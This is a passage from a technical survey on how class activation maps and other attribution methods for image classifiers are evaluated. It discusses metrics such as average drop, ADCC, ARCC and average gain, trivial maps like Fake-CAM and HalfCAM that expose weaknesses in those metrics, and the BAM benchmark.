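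They tested Fake-CAM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with six networks. The real methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, a smoothed Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and, on VGG-16 only, XGrad-CAM, which derives its weights from axioms. The table compares Fake-CAM with Score-CAM on average drop and increase because Score-CAM had the best scores of the real methods on every network. For deletion, where lower is better, the table gives the worst score of any real method. All numbers are percentages.

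| Network | Drop, Fake-CAM | Drop, Score-CAM | Increase, Fake-CAM | Increase, Score-CAM | Deletion, Fake-CAM | Deletion, worst real method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 26.13 | 45.51 | 24.75 | 32.87 | 11.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.24 | 12.81 | 45.37 | 40.41 | 31.12 | 13.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 8.61 | 47.54 | 46.00 | 38.06 | 17.49 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 7.20 | 43.98 | 47.93 | 43.66 | 18.66 |
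| ResNeXt-50 | 0.34 | 7.20 | 46.70 | 45.70 | 41.67 | 20.73 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.26 | 5.37 | 42.43 | 47.70 | 48.90 | 20.47 |

The result for average drop is unambiguous. The paper also says that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on average increase for all six networks, but in its own figures Score-CAM did better with ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101, and Grad-CAM++ was also slightly ahead with ResNeXt-101, at 42.63%.

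Average increase is still a poor metric. Blacking out one corner pixel changes the confidence very slightly, up about as often as down, so a map with no information should score a little under 50%. Score-CAM's best result was 47.93%. A score like this could mean that the maps isolate the evidence very well on half the photographs, or that they do almost nothing.

Fake-CAM did not fool the deletion metric, on which it had the worst score for every network, by 18 to 28 points. Nearly all its pixels are tied, so the order of removal depends on how the program breaks ties. It also had the worst insertion score on five networks, though on VGG-16 it beat three of the five real methods. Pham writes that Poppi and colleagues showed insertion and deletion to be as easy to inflate as the other two scores, but the deletion results show the opposite. However, another trivial map, a random one, scored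 about as well on deletion as Grad-CAM in experiments by Nieradzik and colleagues.

Average drop may also misrank real methods, because their maps differ in how much of the photograph they let through. *JAFAR* (2025) compares ten ways of getting sharper Grad-CAM maps out of a vision transformer, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs that the transformer had classified correctly. Its version of the test keeps every pixel with a positive score at full brightness and blacks out the rest. The method that kept the fewest pixels (9.4%) had the highest drop, at 66.9%, and the method that kept the most (69.6%) had the lowest, at 8.5%. Across all ten, the rank correlation between the share of pixels kept and the drop works out at −0.87, so ranking these methods by average drop is close to ranking them by how many pixels they keep.

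One possible remedy is to control for size. *Shap-CAM* (2022) limits how many pixels of a map may be positive before it computes the drop, which would rule out a map of all ones.

### Coherency, complexity and ADCC

Poppi and colleagues chose to combine average drop with two other scores. **Coherency** measures whether a method gives the same map again when it receives the masked photograph. If $M(x)$ is the map for photograph $x$, and $r$ is the correlation between $M(x)$ and $M(x \odot M(x))$, then

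$$C = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. **Complexity**, $K$, is the average value of the map. (The paper prints it as a sum over pixels, but the percentages it reports require an average.) The small Grad-CAM map above has a complexity of 0.31. With the average drop $D$ as a fraction, the combined score, **ADCC**, is the harmonic mean of three quantities that should all be high:

$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C} + \dfrac{1}{1-K} + \dfrac{1}{1-D}}$$

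On VGG-16, Score-CAM had a coherency of 93.83%, a complexity of 20.27% and an average drop of 26.13%:

$$\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{0.9383} + \dfrac{1}{0.7973} + \dfrac{1}{0.7387}} = \frac{3}{1.066 + 1.254 + 1.354} = 0.8166$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one of its parts is low. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but only one of its 50,176 pixels is zero, so $1-K$ is about 0.00002. Its ADCC is 0.006%, which Poppi and colleagues round to 0.01%. An ordinary average of the three parts would be about 67%.

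Score-CAM had the highest ADCC on four networks and Grad-CAM on the two ResNeXt networks. With ResNeXt-50, Score-CAM lost only 7.20% of the confidence, compared with 28.06% for Grad-CAM, and was better on deletion and insertion. Grad-CAM still had the higher ADCC, 76.09% against 75.38%, because its complexity was lower, at 25.57% against 46.86%.

Other researchers adopted the combined score. Pham compares CAM methods by ADCC alone, and *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation* (2025) uses it on the grounds that average drop is not sufficient by itself. *JAFAR* also reports it, but measures complexity as the share of pixels above zero, so its scores are not comparable with those of Poppi and colleagues.

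### Is a consistent or compact map more faithful?

ADCC depends on two premises besides the one behind average drop: that a good map reproduces itself, and that it is small.

Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that coherency is highest for a method that ignores changes in the image. A method that highlights the same central blob in every photograph would score 100%, as Fake-CAM did. A faithful method can lose points. Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays adds up the evidence from two printed crosses, and a faithful map gives the left cross a score of 1 and the right cross 0.3. Multiplying the X-ray by this map may make the right cross too faint for the classifier to detect. A faithful map of the dimmed X-ray should then give the right cross a zero. The two maps differ because the classifier no longer responds to the right cross.

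Small maps are easier to read, but a classifier may rely on a large area of the image. If it recognises gazelles by grass that fills most of the photograph, a map that shows all the grass has high complexity. A smaller map that shows a single patch could keep the confidence just as high while leaving out the rest of what the classifier uses.

The workshop version of the paper gives scores for single photographs, including one of a plate of carbonara classified by ResNet-50. All four methods had a drop of zero and a coherency between 95.6% and 98.6% on that photograph.

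| Method | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.57% | 92.17% |
| Score-CAM | 34.30% | 84.79% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.43% | 79.31% |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 58.80% | 67.07% |

Poppi and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's map is the best because it is the least complex. These numbers show that the region the map highlights was enough for the prediction, but not whether ResNet-50 also used the rest of the plate.

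Complexity also depends on contrast. Squaring the values of the 4 by 4 map lowers its complexity from 0.31 to 0.18, and taking square roots raises it to 0.46. Someone could therefore lower a method's complexity score by changing how it scales its output, without learning anything more about the classifier, although a darker mask might increase the drop in confidence.

### HalfCAM

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, found a trivial map that fools ADCC. The map, **HalfCAM**, is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel set to 0 and another set to 1. The evaluation first rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, and these two pixels keep the other values at 0.5.

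Multiplying a photograph by HalfCAM roughly halves its brightness. If the classifier can still recognise the object, the drop is small. HalfCAM has a complexity of 0.5, and because it is always the same, its coherency is 1. If the drop is 0.1, its ADCC is

$$\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{1} + \dfrac{1}{0.5} + \dfrac{1}{0.9}} = 0.73$$

That is well above the 0.54 that Grad-CAM scored on VGG-16 and close to the 0.76 of Grad-CAM++. A darker constant map might score higher. If a classifier lost 20% of its confidence at 30% brightness, a constant map of 0.3 would score 0.82, the same as Score-CAM.

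Domeniconi and colleagues ran HalfCAM, a random map and a map of ones with a single zero on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using four networks, one of them a transformer. HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods. (Their printed formula for average drop divides by the masked confidence instead of the original one, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 would count as 100%. This may be a misprint.)

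JAFAR's version of complexity would penalize HalfCAM, since nearly all the pixels in HalfCAM's map are above zero. But a fixed rectangle of ones covering the middle half of every photograph would have perfect coherency and a complexity of 0.5 under either definition. Its drop would probably be moderate, since the subject is usually in the middle.

### ARCC

Domeniconi and colleagues replace average drop with a score based on ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps from their surroundings. They remove 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the least important and once with the most important. The score, $R$, is the average difference in class probability between the two:

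$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k}\Big(f(x_{\text{least},k}) - f(x_{\text{most},k})\Big), \qquad \text{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C} + \dfrac{1}{1-K} + \dfrac{1}{R}}$$

HalfCAM doesn't rank the pixels meaningfully, so removing one end of its ranking before the other should make little difference. If $R$ is 0.02, its ARCC is 0.06. In the experiments, all three trivial maps scored low on ROAD and ARCC, while the real methods scored high.

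ARCC keeps coherency and complexity, with the weaknesses described above, and inherits ROAD's preference for blurry maps. Its harmonic mean also makes no sense when $R$ is negative, which happens whenever a map ranks the pixels the wrong way round.

Domeniconi and colleagues give one reason not to use ROAD alone. They raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of one eighth, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and makes most of the picture look important. The ranking of the pixels didn't change, so the ROAD score stayed at 0.71, but ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. That drop makes sense if the aim is to judge the heatmap a person will see.

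The same sensitivity can raise scores for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The paper also introduces RefineCAM, which multiplies the maps from several layers pixel by pixel, and compares it with the geometric mean, which is a root of the same product. Taking a root doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, so the ROAD scores should be the same. Yet plain multiplication had the higher ARCC for four of five CAM methods, for example 0.63 against 0.57 for Grad-CAM++. Domeniconi and colleagues suggest that multiplication filters out noise better. A simpler explanation is that the product has lower values than its root and therefore lower complexity.

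### Shapes on busy backgrounds

To find out which metrics to trust, Domeniconi and colleagues built images for which they could argue that the right answer was known. Each image contains a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, which gives six classes. The shapes vary in colour, size, position and rotation, and lie on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The test backgrounds don't appear in training, and all six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, so the ground truth is the shape.

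They trained four networks, which reached about 99% accuracy, and made maps with five CAM methods and five others, including LIME and Integrated Gradients. They scored each map by its cosine similarity to the ground truth:

$$\text{sim} = \frac{\sum_i a_i g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $g_i$ are the values of the map and the ground truth at pixel $i$. They then measured how strongly each metric, computed without the ground truth, correlated with this similarity. ARCC had the highest correlation and average drop the lowest. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset in which maps are scored by removing parts of birds. Average drop again came last, and ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

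The design rules out one important problem, since a classifier can't use the background to guess the class. But the classifier may still use only part of the shape, or pixels outside it. A single corner may be enough to rule out a circle. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network has to look inside, where the empty one shows only background. A faithful map might therefore highlight part of the shape and some of the background. High accuracy shows that the networks found the information about the class, but not which pixels they got it from. Of the three meanings of ground truth, this one is closest to the data.

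Cosine similarity also favours compact maps. Suppose a shape covers 4% of an image, and a map scores the shape's pixels 1 and all others 0.5. The map ranks the pixels perfectly and has a Pearson correlation of 1 with the ground truth, but its cosine similarity is only 0.38. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found the same weakness when testing metrics for descriptions of single neurons. Adding 1 to every activation reduced cosine similarity's score in that test from 99.07% to 0.93%, while the other metrics' scores didn't change. The paper recommends Pearson correlation instead.

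ARCC penalises diffuse maps too, through complexity, so it has a built-in advantage over ROAD in this comparison. This may be why its lead disappeared on FunnyBirds. The finding about average drop is more secure because average drop came last on two datasets with different kinds of ground truth. Both results are limited by the choice of layer, since the researchers made all the CAM maps from the end of each network's shallowest stage, whereas most people use the last convolutional layer.

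### Average gain

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, responded to Fake-CAM in a different way. They kept the masked photograph and added a third score, **average gain**, which measures how much the confidence rises as a share of how much it could have risen:

$$\text{AG} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,O_i - Y_i)}{1 - Y_i}$$

The four invented photographs at the start of this section have gains of 0%, 0%, 75% and 10%, for an average of 21%. Unlike average increase, this score distinguishes photograph C from photograph D. Fake-CAM barely changes the confidence, so its gain is almost zero. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percent.

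| Method | Average drop | Average increase | Average gain | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 46.0 | 1.6 | 50.7 | 28.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 44.4 | 17.6 | 66.3 | 14.7 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 56.7 | 26.6 | 65.7 | 16.3 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 92.8 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 19.7 |

Opti-CAM is Zhang, Torres and colleagues' own method. For each photograph, it searches for the channel weights that maximise the logit of the masked photograph. Average gain measures nearly the same quantity, so a high score shows that the search worked but is little evidence that the map is faithful. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) had already reported that one of its models did best on a metric resembling that model's training objective. Opti-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 on insertion and deletion, which it doesn't optimise.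 Zhang and colleagues attribute this to those tests favouring small, compact maps.

Average gain also isn't enough on its own. A map that isolates exactly what the classifier uses but leaves the confidence at 0.90 has a gain of zero, the same as a map that destroys the prediction. Tiny increases also count heavily when the confidence is already close to 1. For example, a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is a gain of 50%.

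The same researchers used these scores to question the practice of judging maps against marked objects. With VGG-16, the average drop was 67.2% when they used the box around the object as the map, and 44.0% when they showed everything except the box. They conclude that the network relies on context as well as the object, and that a map that localises the object well does not necessarily explain the classifier well. This is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly, because both masked versions are out-of-distribution inputs.

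Reported drops are also hard to compare between papers. For Grad-CAM with VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation set, *Grad-CAM++* reports an average drop of 46.56%, Poppi and colleagues report 66.42%, and Zhang, Torres and colleagues report 14.2%. These gaps are larger than most differences between methods within a paper. The papers may have scaled the maps differently or used different versions of the network.

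Average gain has had a mixed reception. JAFAR reports it alongside the older scores. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues leave out average drop and average increase because of the criticism, but report deletion and insertion instead of average gain. Domeniconi and colleagues don't include average gain among the metrics they compare. The older scores remain in use. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) still lists them among the field's metrics. *Towards interpretable AI with quantum annealing feature selection* (2026) uses average drop to check whether a chosen subset of activation maps is as good as the full set, and takes a lower drop as confirmation. A lower drop could also mean that the subset's map lets more of the photograph through.

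### Choosing trivial maps to test a metric

A trivial map is a simple way to test a metric without knowing which pixels matter to the classifier. The map contains no information about the model, so a metric that gives it a good score must be measuring something else. But the result depends on which trivial map the researcher chooses. A map of ones gets the best possible average drop, a map of zeros has the best possible complexity, and any fixed map with some variation has perfect coherency.

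Poppi and colleagues tested ADCC on Fake-CAM, the map it was designed to exclude, and ADCC did exclude it. But another map, HalfCAM, later exposed a remaining flaw in ADCC. Domeniconi and colleagues likewise tested ARCC on the maps that had motivated it. A harder test would be to search for the uninformative map that scores highest on the finished formula.

A soft blob in the centre of every photograph is a good candidate for fooling ARCC. Its coherency would be 1 and its complexity could be 0.2. It would also do reasonably well on ROAD with ImageNet photographs, because removing the centre usually removes the subject. If $R$ were 0.3, its ARCC would be 0.54. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.37 before refinement and 0.51 after in Domeniconi and colleagues' results for ResNet18 on ImageNet. The blob would not have the same advantage on their own dataset, where the shapes appear in random positions.

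These loopholes matter more when researchers optimise a metric directly. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) automatically generates new CAM formulas that score well on a chosen metric, and presents this as a way to remove human bias. If average drop, one of the metrics it describes, were the only target and the map's size were not limited, the best-scoring formula would highlight the whole photograph.

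## Relative feature importance: comparing models and images when only the order is known

Trivial maps can expose a bad metric, but they can't show which of two real attribution methods is better. That comparison requires some known fact about the classifier itself. Yang and Kim's benchmark, BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), introduced in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), uses only relative importance. A researcher can train two networks so that a dog in a photograph matters more to the first than to the second, even though nobody knows exactly how much it matters to either. A good method should then give the dog higher scores in its maps for the first network.

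### One image, two labels

Yang and Kim cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them into photographs from MiniPlaces, which are labelled by the kind of place they show. They used ten kinds of object (such as dogs, birds and backpacks) and ten kinds of scene (such as bamboo forests, bedrooms and corn fields), with 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. Of these 100,000 images, 90,000 are for training and 10,000 for validation, according to the *BAM* page on PyPI, which describes the software they released. Each object is a third to a half the size of the scene and appears in a random place.

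Every image has two correct labels, such as "dog" and "bamboo forest". Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Dogs appear equally often in all ten scenes, so a dog doesn't help distinguish a bedroom from a corn field.

They call the dog a **common feature**, a recognisable set of pixels that appears in every image of one or more classes. Its **commonality**, $k$, is the share of classes in which it appears. For the scene classifier, the pasted objects have a commonality of 1.

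### Does the order hold?

A classifier could still have come to depend on dogs by accident, so Yang and Kim tested both networks by removing parts of the images. The first version of their paper, *BIM* (Yang and Kim, 2019), gives these accuracies. Random guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time.

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
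| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 93.6% |

Each network's accuracy falls to chance when the part it should need is removed, but barely changes when the other part is removed. Deletion tests also require choosing a black, grey or blurred fill for the gap. Yang and Kim avoided that choice by replacing the dog with the scene's own pixels.

The ground truth here is the model, and the evidence for it is better than in most tests of attribution maps. That evidence is still incomplete, because accuracy depends on which class has the highest logit, while Grad-CAM and the gradient explain the logit of one class. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes a hand-built model in which some inputs add the same amount to every logit. The softmax cancels the addition, so these inputs never affect the prediction. If dogs had this effect on the scene classifier,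 a faithful map of the "bamboo forest" logit would highlight the dog, and BAM would count that as a mistake.

*BIM* also compares the network's output with and without the object, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The median divergence was below 0.0000001 when both predictions were correct. This is not conclusive evidence that the object had little effect, because a very confident network's probabilities barely change even when its logits do. With two classes, if the winning logit's lead shrinks from 18 to 16, the divergence is about 0.0000001.

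### From one scene class to all ten

The object and scene classifiers are the extreme cases. For a finer comparison, Yang and Kim trained ten more scene classifiers and varied how many scene classes contained dogs. In the first network's training images, dogs appear only in bamboo forests, so a dog is enough to identify the scene. The number of classes with dogs rises by one with each network, until dogs appear in every class for the tenth and no longer help identify the scene.

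To check that the dog's importance declined, *BIM* removed the dog from test images of bamboo forests. The first network's accuracy on these images fell from 97% to 78%, while the tenth network's fell by only about two percentage points. The change across the ten networks looks abrupt rather than gradual. Accuracy fell by roughly 20 points for networks that had seen dogs in only a few scene classes, and hardly at all for those that had seen them in most. The ten networks therefore mainly test whether a method can tell these two groups apart.

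### The three scores

All three of BAM's metrics start from the average attribution in a region $R$, here the area that the dog covers. After discarding negative scores and rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1, Yang and Kim compute

$$g_R(f,x) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} a_i$$

and write $G_R(f)$ for the average of $g_R$ over images that the network $f$ classifies correctly.

The **model contrast score** compares two networks on the same images. If the region matters more to $f_1$ than to $f_2$,

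$$\text{MCS} = G_R(f_1) - G_R(f_2)$$

and a higher score counts as better. In the main test, $f_1$ is the object classifier and $f_2$ is the scene classifier.

The **input dependence rate** uses only the scene classifier, $f_s$. It compares an image that contains the dog, $x^{+}$, with the same scene without it, $x^{-}$. Bamboo should matter more than a dog, so the region should score lower when the dog is there:

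$$\text{IDR} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[g_R(f_s, x_n^{+}) < g_R(f_s, x_n^{-})\big]$$

Here are invented averages for four images.

| Image | Object classifier, with dog | Scene classifier, with dog | Scene classifier, without dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The model contrast score is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. The input dependence rate is 75%, because the second image has the wrong order.

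Even a perfect method might not reach 100% on real images. Yang and Kim found that removing the object raised the scene classifier's confidence in 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly and left it about the same in the rest, which therefore have no clear order to recover. A perfect method that put half of those in the expected order by chance would score about 93%.

The **input independence rate** needs a dog that makes no difference to the output, and Yang and Kim made one by optimisation. They took a network trained on scenes without objects, started from the pixels of a real dog, and adjusted the added patch $\delta$ by gradient descent to minimise

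$$\|S(x+\delta) - S(x)\| - \eta\,\|\delta\| + \mathcal{R}$$

where $S(x)$ is the list of logits for all classes. The first term keeps the logits where they were. The second keeps the patch visible, since an empty patch would otherwise be the best answer. The last term, $\mathcal{R}$, discourages impossible pixel values and changes outside the dog's area. In one example the list of logits, treated as a vector of length 31.9, moved by only 0.2, and the patch still looked like a dog.

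The metric is the percentage of images in which adding the patch changes the region's average attribution by less than a threshold $t$:

$$\text{IIR} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{|g_R(f, x_n+\delta_n) - g_R(f, x_n)|}{g_R(f, x_n)} < t\right]$$

Yang and Kim set $t$ at 10%, after judging by eye that larger changes were visible. A region that goes from 0.30 to 0.32 passes, and one that goes from 0.30 to 0.36 fails. A region that goes from 0.02 to 0.03 also fails, although few people would notice it in a heatmap. A fall of more than 10% fails too, even though Yang and Kim describe the failures as false positives.

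### Trivial maps and the cost of the test

An edge detector produces the same map for both classifiers, so its model contrast score is zero, apart from small differences in which images each network classifies correctly. A constant map also scores zero on model contrast and input dependence, but it has a perfect input independence rate. A random map has an input dependence rate of about 50%.

A better fake saliency method would highlight whatever the predicted label names, without looking at the network. It would mark the dog for "dog" and the bamboo for "bamboo forest", and do very well on the first two metrics. It would fail the third, because adding the functionless dog would turn the area it covers from bright to dark. This is a good reason to report all three metrics together.

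Yang and Kim point out two advantages of BAM over removal tests. Removal tests assume that there is one set of important pixels whose removal lowers accuracy, which is false when the evidence is redundant, as with the two printed crosses. BAM only requires that the object as a whole matters more in one case than in another. It also takes less computation than retraining for every method. The released package contains 13 networks, while the ROAR experiments needed 2,700.

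### How the methods did

Among the methods that produce maps, Grad-CAM had the highest model contrast, followed by SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM also tracked the dog's falling importance most closely across the ten graded networks. The plain gradient had low contrast. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed from one network to the next, and the dog's edges stayed visible even when the dog was useless for the prediction.

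On input dependence, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the fewest false positives. They were also the exceptions on input independence, where most other methods scored the functionless dog much higher than the scenery it replaced in over 80% of the images. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the dog clearly. Yang and Kim took this as a reason to doubt the common practice of multiplying a map by the image, since that makes a dog that is clearly visible in the image show up clearly in the map too.

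Grad-CAM therefore did well on all three metrics, and the gradient did well on two. However, Grad-CAM fails on some networks designed so that the relevant pixels are known. Yang and Kim conclude that users should choose a method based on which mistakes matter most in their application.

### Is a larger contrast better?

The dog should score higher for the object classifier than for the other, but no one knows by how much, so any positive contrast is consistent with what is known. Ranking methods by the size of the contrast also requires assuming that their scores are on comparable scales.

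Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, show how much this matters. They extended the dataset to 53 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene, with 2,646,328 training images, and kept only cut-out objects that a separate detector could recognise. The table gives their results for ResNet-50. The ratio is the first column divided by the second. Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced contrastive excitation backpropagation along with the pointing game. Li and colleagues define the input dependence rate the other way round, so the last column shows 100% minus their figures.

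| Method | Object classifier | Scene classifier | Contrast | Ratio | Input dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 4.7 | 99.5% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 2.6 | 88.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 2.9 | 91.0% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 | 12 | 79.7% |

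Grad-CAM has by far the largest contrast, which is odd in a test for false positives because it also scores the irrelevant object about ten times as high as the other methods do. Its maps are broad blobs with high values throughout, while a gradient map is mostly dark with scattered bright dots. If only a tenth of the dog's pixels are bright, the region's average can't be much above 0.1, wherever those pixels are. The gradient's score changes proportionally more than Grad-CAM's when the network is changed.

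Li and colleagues call the original score unfair for this reason and propose a **model contrast ratio**, which compares the share of the map's total that falls on the object between the two classifiers. The printed formula subtracts a quantity from itself, apparently by mistake. On this measure Grad-CAM came last of the five methods with ResNet-50, at 0.205, and second with VGG-16, at 0.693. Li and colleagues attribute this to resolution. The last layer of ResNet-50 has a grid of 7 by 7 cells and that of VGG-16 has 14 by 14, so the coarser map spills further over the object's edges. The ratio removes the advantage of bright maps but penalises coarse ones, so it partly tests localisation.

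A larger model contrast score can even be worse. Yang and Kim also scored TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method that Kim had helped to develop, and it had the highest model contrast score of all. TCAV finds a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a concept such as "dog". Rather than a map, it produces a single number, the fraction of images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score.

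In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), including Kim, work out what contrast TCAV should give. A relevant concept should score 1. An irrelevant concept should score 0.5, because a step in its direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. The ideal contrast is therefore 0.5, and a contrast of 1 would mean that TCAV had treated an irrelevant concept as strong evidence against the class. When they ran TCAV on the BAM networks and on a simpler set of coloured bars, irrelevant concepts usually scored close to 0 or 1. *BIM* already contained a hint of this problem, because replacing the concept with random directions gave a contrast of −0.3 between the two classifiers when it should have given none.

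Schrouff and colleagues' alternative adds up gradients along a path through the activations, as Integrated Gradients does through pixels. It gave irrelevant concepts scores near zero and relevant ones positive scores. This is stronger evidence than a large difference between the two groups alone, because it compares each group's scores with a theoretical value.

### Positive scores that should cancel

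Yang and Kim drop negative scores because they are looking for false positives. For methods that give signed scores, this can make a correct map count as a failure.

Suppose a linear model has weights 2 and −1 for a region of two pixels, both with the value 0.1. A patch that raises the first pixel by 0.3 and the second by 0.6 changes the output by +0.6 and −0.6, which cancel, so the patch is functionless in BAM's sense.

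| | First pixel | Second pixel | Average, all scores | Average, positive scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, before | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input, after | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

With the signs kept, the region's average stays the same, as it should, but with the negative score removed, it quadruples. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives exactly the same scores here. The plain gradient stays at 2 and −1 throughout, so it passes with or without the negative score.

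The appendix of the BAM paper uses a similar picture to justify expecting maps to stay the same. In that picture, the search moves the image at right angles to the gradient, which is fixed because the model is fixed. But a fixed model has a fixed gradient only if it is linear. In a deep network the gradient also depends on the image, and a large patch could change it substantially. The argument also starts from the gradient, so it's not surprising that the gradient does well on the test.

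It is unclear how much of the 80% failure rate comes from dropping negative scores. Dropping them can't explain all of it, since Guided Backpropagation highlights edges whatever the network does. Someone looking at a signed map would also still see the dog, in a mixture of red and blue.

### A functionless dog with working parts

The input independence rate has a deeper problem, which would remain even if the signs were kept. The patch as a whole leaves the output unchanged, but its individual pixels may still matter. Suppose the bamboo in the region had added 2 to the logit for "bamboo forest". The dog that covers it might add 5 through its ears, which resemble leaves, and subtract 3 through its body. The output is the same as before, but covering the ears would now lower the logit by about 5, so a faithful map should highlight them.

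Yang and Kim's search makes this kind of cancellation likely, because it adjusts the dog's pixels until their combined effect matches that of the scenery they hide. A simple check would be to remove the patch piece by piece. If no piece changed the output, alone or in combination with others, the dog would be irrelevant in the sense the test requires.

Lee and colleagues treat cancellation in the opposite way. One of their hand-built models has pairs of inputs in which the second cancels the effect of the first. Gradient-based methods scored both inputs zero, which Lee and colleagues count as an error because the first input would have had an effect without the second. The mean squared error was 0.175 for Integrated Gradients and 0.055 for a method that samples Shapley values. The zeros would have been correct under the rule behind the input independence rate, which is that the map should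 not change if the output does not. Neither rule is mistaken, because the input independence rate concerns the net effect of a group of inputs, while Lee and colleagues assess the effect of each input in the group.

The released test set is also narrow. PyPI lists 100 images with the functionless patch, all of bamboo forests and all with a dog.

### From a method's average to a single map

BAM tests only for false positives, and *BIM* leaves tests for missed features to later work. In practice, though, the model contrast score reflects both kinds of error. A method can score low either because it highlights the dog for the scene classifier or because it misses the dog for the object classifier. Guided Backpropagation's contrast of 0.024 in Li and colleagues' results reflects the second problem as much as the first, since it gave the object only 0.050 when only the object mattered. The other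 two metrics don't use the object classifier, so a method that always missed important objects could still do well on them.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that BAM compares models instead of measuring performance directly, and they prefer a framework that removes parts of synthetic birds and records the change in output. In their survey of existing toolkits, Lee and colleagues list BAM as having no ground truth available. That is too harsh if a known order counts as ground truth, but BAM does lack target values for the pixels of a map. If two maps of the same dog had the same average attribution, they would get the same score, even if one highlighted the head and the other the tail.

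This limits what a hospital could learn from BAM. Suppose an engineer has a pneumonia classifier and a map that highlights the printed cross. The engineer could apply BAM's idea by printing the cross on every X-ray, healthy or not, and training a second classifier for which the cross is a common feature. If removing the cross confirmed that only the first classifier depended on it, a good attribution method should highlight the cross less for the second. This comparison would fairly test the attribution method on the hospital's own images, but it would not show that the map for any one patient is right, because a method can be correct on average and still be wrong on many images.

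### Natural photographs

Pasted dogs have sharp outlines and float in bamboo, so the results may not carry over to ordinary photographs. Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on BAM doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, but they argue that BAM is an easier test and that a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones. They add that giving lower scores to less important features is a good property on any dataset.

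The reply works best for failures that don't depend on the pasting. It's weaker for methods that highlight edges, since the cut-out objects have unusually strong edges and a natural photograph might mislead these methods less. It also doesn't support the methods that pass. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) describe BAM as covering only simple reasoning, in which a network relies on a single region. Their results for such cases roughly agree with Yang and Kim's. When they trained networks to rely on several interacting regions, most methods did much worse, so Grad-CAM's good results on BAM may not extend to a classifier that combines evidence from different places.

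Li and colleagues found that rankings can change even within the same kind of test. Yang and Kim had reported that Grad-CAM did about as well as the gradient on input dependence. On the larger dataset, Grad-CAM was clearly behind the gradient with ResNet-50. With VGG-16 it fell to 80.4%, fourth of five methods, while the gradient reached 99.4%. Guided Backpropagation, one of the weaker methods with ResNet-50, came second with VGG-16 at 97.3%. Li and colleagues also saw rankings change with the settings used for the same network. They doubt that a ranking from either dataset applies elsewhere, though they still consider the benchmark a rigorous test for new methods. The gradient's result on input dependence is the most stable of these findings because it holds for both datasets and both networks.

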